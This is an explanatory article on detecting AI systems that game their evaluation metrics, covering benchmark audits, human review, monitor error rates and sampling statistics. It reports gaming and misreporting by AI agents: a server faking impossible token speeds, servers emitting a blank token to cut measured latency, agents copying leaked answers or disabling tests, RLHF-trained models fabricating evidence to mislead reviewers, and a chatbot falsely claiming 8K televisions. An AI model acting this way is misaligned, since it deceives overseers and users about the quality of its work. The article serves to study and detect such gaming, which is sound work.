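# Detecting When AI Systems Game Their Evaluation Metrics: Inflated Accuracy and Inflated Confidence

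## What it means to game a metric, and what can reveal it

Developers judge AI systems by scores, such as the share of tests a program passes, the rating a judge gives an answer, or the time a server takes to respond. Training algorithms change a model to raise its score, and developers keep whichever version or answer scored best. As a result, a system can end up scoring better without doing its task any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, specification gaming or gaming the metric. Detecting it requires evidence about the task that does not come from the score itself.

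*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents get two hours to make a language model run faster on a single graphics processor, contains an extreme case. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex delivered a server that reported generating 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second, at 6.4 nanoseconds per token. The unoptimised baseline took 41 milliseconds per token, so on paper the agent had made the model about six million times faster, but the processor needs far longer than 6.4 nanoseconds just to start a calculation. To stop agents from gaining speed by wrecking the model, the benchmark also required the server to reach 95% of the baseline's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. The baseline answered 128 correctly, so the server needed at least 122 to pass, and it got 122.

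It could pass because the quality check graded only an answer letter, the speed test called for up to 8,192 tokens of continuous text, and nothing forced the server to treat both kinds of request alike. Guessing among ten options would yield about 50 right answers, so the server was not just emitting random letters. *INFERENCEBENCH* describes the result as consistent with plausible or cached answers on the quality check and a bypassed workload on the speed test. A separate check, in which a language model read the server's launch script, the logs and the record of the agent's work, flagged 11 of 180 runs, including this one.

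### Metric and target

In this case, the metric (the number that scored the agent) was time per token, and the target (what the metric should stand for) was a server that does the model's full work faster. Two other runs in the same benchmark gamed their metric more subtly. Their metric was the delay before the first token of a reply to a very long prompt, and both servers sent a single blank space before they had begun to process the prompt. The measured delay fell below 3 milliseconds, against 840 for the baseline. The model then answered as usual, so only the delay measurement was invalid.

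Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses $\hat{J}$ for the expected metric, the average score a system would earn over the whole range of tasks, and $J$ for the expected target, the average quality of its work over the same range. A system games the metric when it raises $\hat{J}$ in a way that brings no matching rise in $J$. The plainest sign is $\hat{J}$ going up while $J$ goes down, though Wahi points out that an exploit can also leave $J$ unchanged. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) examines when a metric is safe from gaming, in the sense that raising it can never lower the target. If the system may behave in any way, including at random, the metric is safe only when either it or the target is constant. Other safe pairs of metric and target exist when the range of possible behaviour is finite.

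A metric's errors can be gamed only if they favour some outputs over others. If a judge adds one point to every answer, the gap $\hat{J} - J$ is one point, but the ranking of answers is still correct, so choosing by score does no harm.

The definition does not refer to what the system wanted or understood. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly holds that cheating on an evaluation spoils the measurement because it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

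Scores can also mislead for other reasons, and a monitor (any procedure, human or automated, that flags suspected gaming) will encounter all of them. An agent that misreads its task and fails has made an honest error, and its score falls along with the quality of its work. A faulty test gives wrong scores even before anyone optimises against it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on systems that review contracts and code, describes an import bug that recorded some clauses as compliant although the human reviewer had written that they were not. As a result, an agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses lost the point. This was only a scoring error until an automated optimiser, rewriting the agent's instructions to raise the score, deleted the tax rules. The score improved and the agent got worse, which is gaming by the definition above even though nobody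 had tried to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In one of its settings, a programming problem has an incorrect test case, and the paper counts it as gaming to write code that passes every test, including the incorrect one.

Ordinary overfitting is a different kind of gap, in which the score on the tuning cases is a poor estimate of $\hat{J}$ itself. In Wahi's field report, a language model that rated code agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Scoring fresh cases in the same way exposes this gap. It doesn't expose a system that has learned to produce outputs a judge overrates, because the judge will overrate its outputs on fresh cases too.

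Gaming is hardest to distinguish from the effects of a metric that was too narrow from the start. A model may truly improve at multiple-choice medical questions without getting better at advising patients. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it claims to, and distinguishes it from saturation, where the top systems score too close together to compare. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the extreme example of a metric that is the target with its sign reversed. Optimising it would ruin performance, but hardly anyone would call that hacking, because the metric was never a reasonable stand-in for the target. It therefore helps to check whether the metric tracked the target before optimisation began. If it never did, the test needs replacing and there may be no gaming to detect.

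### How a score reshapes a system

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) attributes this effect in AI to compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so very different outputs can earn the same score. For instance, a grader that looks only at the last line of a proof can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark. Optimisation then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce.

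Wahi distinguishes three ways this happens. The most familiar is training, which adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters behind its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Training can make extremely rare behaviour routine, and a reviewer who looks at the weights learns little about what has changed.

Selection leaves the model alone. In best-of-n selection the system draws n candidate outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Wahi works this through for a toy model with five possible outputs. The best of them turns up in 16% of draws, with a true worth of 0.9 and a score of 0.8. Two rare outputs score higher than that although they are worse. One, at 3.5% of draws, is worth 0.4 and scores 0.92; the other, at 0.5%, is worth 0.1 and scores a perfect 1. If $F_i$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than output $i$, selection returns output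 $i$ with probability $F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n$, which gives these averages:

| Candidates drawn (n) | Expected metric | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Searching over up to about eight candidates improves the system's performance. Beyond that, the search mostly finds the grader's mistakes, and by a hundred candidates the system performs worse than it did with no selection, even though the metric has risen throughout. This pattern depends on where the grader errs. When Wahi puts the largest error on the most common output instead, selection makes performance worse from the start. The toy model is not evidence of how often real systems behave like this, but it shows that a rising score does not indicate which row of the table a system is in.

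The remaining route is through the text of the prompt. An optimiser, often a language model, revises the instructions or examples that a system receives with every task, and keeps the revisions that score well. In Wahi's contract-review work, a language model judged whether an agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched the human reviewer's. The optimiser's revision had the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases full of words the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. A revised prompt is easier to inspect than weights because anyone can read it, but a short edit can have effects that its wording does not suggest.

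Real systems combine these routes. A prompt makes an exploit more common, selection then favors outputs that use it, and training on those outputs builds it into the weights. Someone who checks only the last step can miss where the exploit began.

### Inflated accuracy and inflated confidence

Accuracy gaming makes the reported rate of correct or successful results too high. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sorts the cases they found into two forms. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives the answer away, for example by searching the internet for a published walkthrough of a security exercise. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks inside a program so that its tests pass. The center found both forms in its own test logs,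 at rates whose lower bounds ranged from 0.1% to 4.8%.

Contamination can greatly inflate a score. Agents in Wahi's early runs could read files left over from previous evaluations, which contained the expected answers. Runs that used these files scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis test. With the files removed and no tools to look for others, the same system scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). An expert who checks only the answer will find nothing wrong with a copied one, because it is correct. Grader gaming, by contrast, usually leaves a defect in the work, such as a program that does not do its job, so a careful second look at the output can be enough to detect it.

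Confidence inflation occurs when a system's stated confidence in its answers exceeds its accuracy. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models had to name the author of a text and say how sure they were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. Claude models in the same experiment were underconfident.

An inflated score does the most harm when it determines which outputs people check. *Sem-Detect* (2026) classifies peer reviews as written by humans, written by AI or polished by AI. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it settles 79% of reviews automatically, at 94.7% accuracy, and passes the rest to people. Out of 1,000 reviews, that makes 790 automatic verdicts, about 42 of them wrong, and 210 reviews for people to check. This division works because the tool's confidence averages 0.91 on correct verdicts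 and 0.72 on incorrect ones. If an update raised every confidence score to 0.9 without changing any verdicts, the tool would settle every review automatically, including the hard cases. The inflation would also be hard to detect, because people would no longer check the cases that could reveal it.

The evidence is mixed on how well such a threshold works for language models. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested four families of open models and found that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a fabricated one only about 28% to 36% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A filter that accepted those models' most confident answers would favour fabrications. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can state useful confidence without special training. But it also found that rewording the request for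 a confidence figure, with the answer held fixed, could move the figure across a threshold. A threshold validated for one model and one wording therefore needs checking again when either changes.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Four quantities describe the mistakes a monitor makes. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 cases, and the system gamed its metric in 50 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
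|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that involve gaming, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of gaming cases that the monitor flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags, 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 78, or about 51%. Despite the high recall and low false positive rate, nearly half of the monitor's flags are wrong because honest cases far outnumber gaming cases.

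With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

The same monitor's precision drops to about 17% when gaming occurs in 1% of cases and rises to 83% when it occurs in 20%. A precision figure from one setting therefore does not carry over to a setting with a different base rate. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 95% of the cases in the table.

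In a manual audit of 50 runs from *INFERENCEBENCH*, the judge had missed one violation and wrongly flagged no honest runs. Recall is the share of violating runs that the judge flagged, so one miss in 50 runs does not mean 98% recall. If the judge correctly flagged five violating runs in the sample, its recall was five in six, or 83%. If it correctly flagged eleven, its recall was 92%.

To fill in such a table, evaluators need a way to identify gaming that doesn't rely on the metric. An independent judgment, usually from a careful human reviewer, can show that explanations full of the right phrases contain no better analysis. Changing the test can remove the opportunity for gaming, as when the contract-review agents lost access to the old files and their score fell by a third. A record of the agent's commands, files and stated reasoning can show how it reached a result that looks faultless,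 and such a record exposed the server with the impossible speed. To detect inflated confidence, evaluators need to compare the system's stated confidence with how often it was right, including on answers that escaped review because the system was so confident.

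## Comparing reported scores with human judgement

The most direct check on a score is to have qualified people judge the same outputs by the standard the score is meant to represent. If 60% of a coding agent's fixes pass the tests, experienced programmers can read the fixes and decide how many they would accept into a real project. Reviewers also make errors because they are inconsistent, run short of time and sometimes believe a confident wrong answer, so much of the procedure consists of measuring how reliable they are.

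### Running a blind comparison

Evaluators start by sampling both outputs that the metric passed and outputs that it failed. If reviewers see only passes, every disagreement lowers the human score, and the metric will look too generous even if it wrongly fails just as many outputs as it wrongly passes.

Reviewers should not know who or what produced an output. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) asked programmers to rate how willing they would be to accept a code change without further explanation if it had passed a project's automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated an AI-generated change lower than a human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. A good reputation can also help an agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 fixes that coding agents had submitted to speed up public software projects.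 Projects accepted 31% to 37% of fixes from agents that were new to the project or had a poor record there, against 70% from agents with a good record. The kind of problem and the kind of fix made no detectable difference.

The reviewers then apply the full standard they would use at work, because asking them whether the code would pass the tests would only reproduce the tests' mistakes. The evaluators mix in unlabelled cases whose quality they already know, to measure how often the reviewers reject good work. A second reviewer independently judges some of the cases, which shows how much a verdict depends on who gives it. With both measurements, the evaluators can compare the human verdicts with the metric.

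### METR's study of code that passed its tests

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, carried out most of this procedure on SWE-bench Verified and published the results in its *Notes* in March 2026. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. For each task, an agent receives a description of a real problem and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. The agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and hidden tests determine whether it passes.

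METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code. Two came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the tasks, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They worked on GitHub, as maintainers normally do, and METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. It asked them to decide as they would in real life, with two exceptions. They could not run the projects' automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

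METR mixed the AI patches with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged (accepted into their code). On re-review, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, about 32 of the 47. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment because the human patches all pass the tests.

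Even after this correction, the test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 (a range of about 19 to 29 points). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, though the Sphinx and pytest figures each reflect one person's standards.

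The test scores also rose from older to newer models by 9.6 points a year more than the maintainers' verdicts, but with a standard error of 5.5, that difference could easily be chance. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.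 GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

### What the human baseline corrects

Dividing by 0.68 treats the reviewers' errors as running in one direction. It assumes that they reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. Suppose instead that they accept good patches at a rate $s$ and bad ones at a rate $q$. If they accept a share $a$ of all patches, the share that is truly good is

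$$g = \frac{a - q}{s - q}.$$

With $s = 0.68$ and $q = 0$, an acceptance rate of 34% gives METR's figure of 50%. If reviewers accept one bad patch in ten ($q = 0.1$), the same acceptance rate gives 41%. Evaluators can't estimate $q$ from human patches that were previously merged. They would have to include some patches that they know to be bad.

The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. From sampling error alone, it could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's standard errors don't account for this uncertainty. METR also warns that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches because these were already part of their projects. That would have made the baseline too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

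In its main analysis, METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had failed a patch that deserved to pass. The 31 patches were not a random sample, but such errors would have to be much more common to close a 24-point gap.

METR also notes that it studied one benchmark with one agent program and gave each agent a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. The newest model tested was released in autumn 2025, and by mid-November 2026 METR's *Notes* listed no repeat with newer ones, so the 24-point figure should not be applied to current agents.

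### Why a gap is not yet gaming

METR's comparison shows that the tests overstate how useful the patches were, but not that any model gamed them. SWE-bench's tests do not measure code quality, so a clumsy patch that solves the problem passes legitimately. Even a patch that passes without solving the problem may be an ordinary mistake that the tests were not thorough enough to catch.

The case for gaming would be much stronger if the gap grew as developers optimised a model against the tests, while the tasks and the reviewing standard stayed the same. The extra points would then come from something that reviewers do not value. METR's closest evidence for this is its trend across models, but the trend is statistically weak, and the models differ in many ways besides how hard their developers worked on test scores.

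An identified exploit can show that a score is inflated without any trend. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, dropped a related coding test called SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes. A comparison with human judgement would probably have missed this, because the projects had already accepted the same patches.

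### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers will often agree by luck, especially when both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their usual mix of verdicts but handed them out at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

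Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, uses an LLM judge to sort review comments into three categories. To validate the judge, its developers relabelled 30 comments, ten from each of the judge's categories, without seeing its verdicts. Their labels matched the judge's on 25 of the 30, or 83.3%. Since the judge had put a third of these comments in each category, random labels would have matched a third of the time, so kappa is $(0.833 - 0.333)/(1 - 0.333) = 0.75$.

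The same raw agreement can be barely better than chance. Suppose two maintainers review 300 patches, each accepts 270, and they agree on 250, which is again 83.3%. They both accept 245 and both reject just 5. Chance agreement is now $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is only 0.07. The evaluators wanted to learn which patches are bad, and the maintainers barely agree on that.

Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases, and a value from a balanced sample such as the one in *SWE-PRBench* may not hold for the judge's everyday work. It is not useful for METR's 47 human patches. The projects had accepted every one of them, so the agreement expected by chance is 68%, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is zero however careful the maintainers were. A high kappa also does not prove that reviewers are right, because they can agree perfectly when the same bad argument has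 misled them all.

### Reviewers who approve wrong answers

Training can make bad arguments more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how RLHF affects reviewers. The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and weak by today's standards.

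One task was to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The other was to write short programs. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the question task, one trained on general chat preferences and one on human ratings of arguments for this task. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

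The reviewers were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, they earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody saw the same question twice. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed the reviewers' verdicts considerably:

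| | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the reviewers ended up doing worse than chance, which would give an error rate of 50%. They put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, incorrect programs usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterwards some passed all of the reviewer's tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so reviewers relied even more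 on their tests. On the questions, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code, and they dispute how far its results apply to ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR Blogposts site, shows that the training program cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the passage at all, and under these conditions a model can learn only to sound right. When they reran the setting with the general reward, their copy of the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

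Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too. When they shortened the passage again, accuracy was little better than guessing, but they still did not see the reward rise while accuracy fell. Some of the original effect must therefore depend on the older model or on the order of reasoning and answer, but they did not find out which. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since people with little time cannot check a long text either, and that such cuts are common in training software.

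This dispute is mainly about whether normal training produces misleading models. The criticism does not undermine the finding that capable, motivated reviewers approved many more wrong answers when the outputs came from a model that had learned to persuade. That finding matters more for anyone using human verdicts to detect gaming, because it means human approval can rise along with the metric while the work gets no better.

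### When people's votes are the metric

Some leaderboards use human judgement as the score. On Chatbot Arena, the most prominent, users compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups, and one rated 10 points higher should win only slightly more than half.

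Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some developers had been testing many private variants of a model there and publishing only the best. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. This is best-of-n selection with the public as the grader. Each measured rating $\hat{\beta}_k$ combines a variant's real strength with luck in the votes, and choosing the highest of $N$ favours the lucky ones:

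$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k].$$

Singh and colleagues tested this in practice by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their simulations are harder to use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

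Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gains followed from a spread of scores that the researchers had simply chosen. It estimated the real effect at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that a policy public since March 2024 lets any developer test variants. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, as Arena operates the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on it.

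Arena is right that a 17-point difference between identical copies is unremarkable. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so two copies would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit this luck by choosing the highest-scoring copy, which out of ten would score about 16 points too high on average. New votes would then gradually remove that advantage, as the operators say.

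Collecting new votes can't remove an advantage in style, because new voters who share a taste for long or flattering answers will keep rewarding them. Training on the leaderboard's data is a similar concern. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%. This raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard relies on an LLM judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

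### What helps reviewers

More time should help human evaluators, though the evidence is indirect. In Wen and colleagues' question task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so careful readers could evidently work them out. But the experiment did not compare different time limits, or experts with novices.

Tools help if they check something the system hasn't learned to satisfy. A few simple tests were poor protection against a model trained to pass simple tests, but the full sets, which averaged 34 tests per problem, still exposed its errors. A tool that looks up each quotation in the source is better at catching invented evidence than a reader judging what sounds plausible. Experts help in a different way because they know the unwritten requirements. For example, METR's maintainers could reject a patch for ignoring a convention that no test checked.

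Often the best way to help reviewers is to show them what happened after someone relied on the output. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. The chatbot's true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked what the customer needed. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 product was suitable gave 0.8. A language model played the customer and rated the service.

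When the simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. The gap between satisfaction and utility grew under optimisation, a sign of gaming that METR's study could not provide. When the customer rated the chatbot after seeing how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and utility rose together. In Liang and colleagues' study with real people, participants were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on such delayed ratings and got better results from it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ratings given without hindsight. RLHF pushed the share of responses with a perfect rating above 80%, while vague wording, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common in a shopping test.

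Checking the outcome of a code change means running the code. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 speed improvements that maintainers had already merged. Eighteen delivered what they promised, 3 made the software faster by less than promised, and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that no test covered. The sample was not random, because all 30 had changed a test. Still, a maintainer can't tell from reading a patch how fast it will run, and the decision to merge evidently did not guarantee the promised speedup.

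### Finding faults in the metric

Human review sometimes shows that the metric itself is wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). That percentage can't be generalised to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, but the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

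In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, one task description covered only one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

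Faults like these make honest scores too low and some passes suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, which indicates that the models had been trained on those tasks.

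At that point the company recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter picked out 286 doubtful tasks. Software engineers and AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined these tasks separately. Five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing any of the automated analysis. That order matters because a reviewer who reads a confident explanation first may check the explanation instead of the task.

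The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 for the agents. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. AI systems can exploit this fault more easily than any other, so an audit by agents alone would have missed many of the tasks most open to gaming.

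The engineers' count also casts doubt on the top score. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 off their list of broken tasks, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on tasks they considered broken. Thin tests can explain at most about 69 of these. In the remaining cases, the model met requirements that were unstated, misleading or needlessly specific. It may have guessed them from the surrounding code or seen the answer.

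*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should be published with an audit trail. The trail would include the results of engineers' reviews of the tasks, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then see whether a model keeps its lead on the tasks that engineers consider sound.

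## Choosing which decisions to review

Expert review is slow. METR's four maintainers judged 296 patches, while a system that approves invoices or sorts complaints may make thousands of decisions a day. Reviewing a few hundred decisions can still test a claim about all of them, provided those few hundred are chosen at random.

### Testing a reported accuracy

Suppose a system has made 10,000 decisions. Its metric passed 9,500 of them, so the operator reports an accuracy of 95%. Reviewers draw 400 decisions at random, judge them without seeing the metric's verdicts, and find that 340 were right. Their estimate of the accuracy is $\hat{p} = 340/400 = 85\%$, with a standard error of

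$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.018.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample's 85% accuracy, from about 81.5% to 88.5%. The reported accuracy of 95% is far outside this interval, so the reviewers can reject the claim. If the system were 95% accurate, a random sample of 400 decisions would contain about 380 correct ones, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The observed 340 is about nine standard deviations below that.

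The total number of decisions hardly affects the interval. A random 400 out of ten million would give practically the same interval, and drawing from only 10,000 makes it about 2% narrower. The number reviewed matters much more, and halving the margin takes four times as many reviews, here 1,600. The interval covers only random sampling variation, so any mistakes by the reviewers need a separate correction, such as the one METR made with human-written patches.

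### How many cases it takes to find rare gaming

A system can be as accurate as reported and still game its metric in a few cases out of a thousand. Reviewers who want to find an example need a sample large enough to contain one. If gaming occurs at rate $b$, a random case is free of it with probability $1-b$, and $n$ random cases are all free of it with probability $(1-b)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the sample that includes at least one gaming case with 95% probability:

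$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-b)}.$$

That comes to 598 cases at a rate of 0.5%, 1,497 at 0.2%, and 2,995 at 0.1%, the bottom of the range that the US government's evaluators reported for cheating in their own test logs. Drawing without repeats from only 10,000 decisions reduces the first two figures to about 580 and 1,390. The 400 reviews that were enough to measure accuracy would have only a 55% chance of including any gaming at a rate of 0.2%. If reviewers recognise only four in five of the gaming cases they see, $0.8b$ replaces $b$ in the formula, and the 0.5% figure rises from 598 to 748.

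Election auditors use the same arithmetic to decide how many batches of ballots to recount. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) points out that the sample sizes assume somebody will investigate glaring anomalies anyway, so a random audit also needs discretionary checks. Likewise, a team auditing an AI system should investigate a result like *INFERENCEBENCH*'s 6.4 nanoseconds per token even if it wasn't randomly selected, but should include it in the random sample's calculations only if it was.

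When a review finds no gaming, the formula can be reversed to give an upper bound on the gaming rate. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, finding no gaming in $n$ sampled cases puts the rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For example, finding none in 300 cases puts the rate below about 1%, so 10,000 decisions could still include up to about 100 cases of gaming.

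### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

Reviewers usually know something about the decisions before they read them. Suppose a monitor marks 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as suspicious, and that 600 of those and 900 of the other 9,000 are wrong. The reviewers don't know how many are wrong in each group, but they can use the marks to divide their 400 reviews between marked and unmarked decisions.

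Simple random sampling ignores whether a decision is marked as suspicious, so the number of suspicious cases in the sample depends on chance. Stratified sampling groups decisions by their marks and fixes how many to draw from each group, for example in proportion to the group's size. Risk-weighted sampling selects suspicious cases at a higher rate than others.

| Design | Suspicious cases reviewed | Other cases reviewed | Errors found, on average | Standard error of accuracy (points) |
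|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 40 | about 360 | 60 | 1.79 |
| Stratified, proportional | 40 | 360 | 60 | 1.62 |
| Stratified, most precise split | 61 | 339 | 71 | 1.59 |
| Risk-weighted, half and half | 200 | 200 | 140 | 1.94 |

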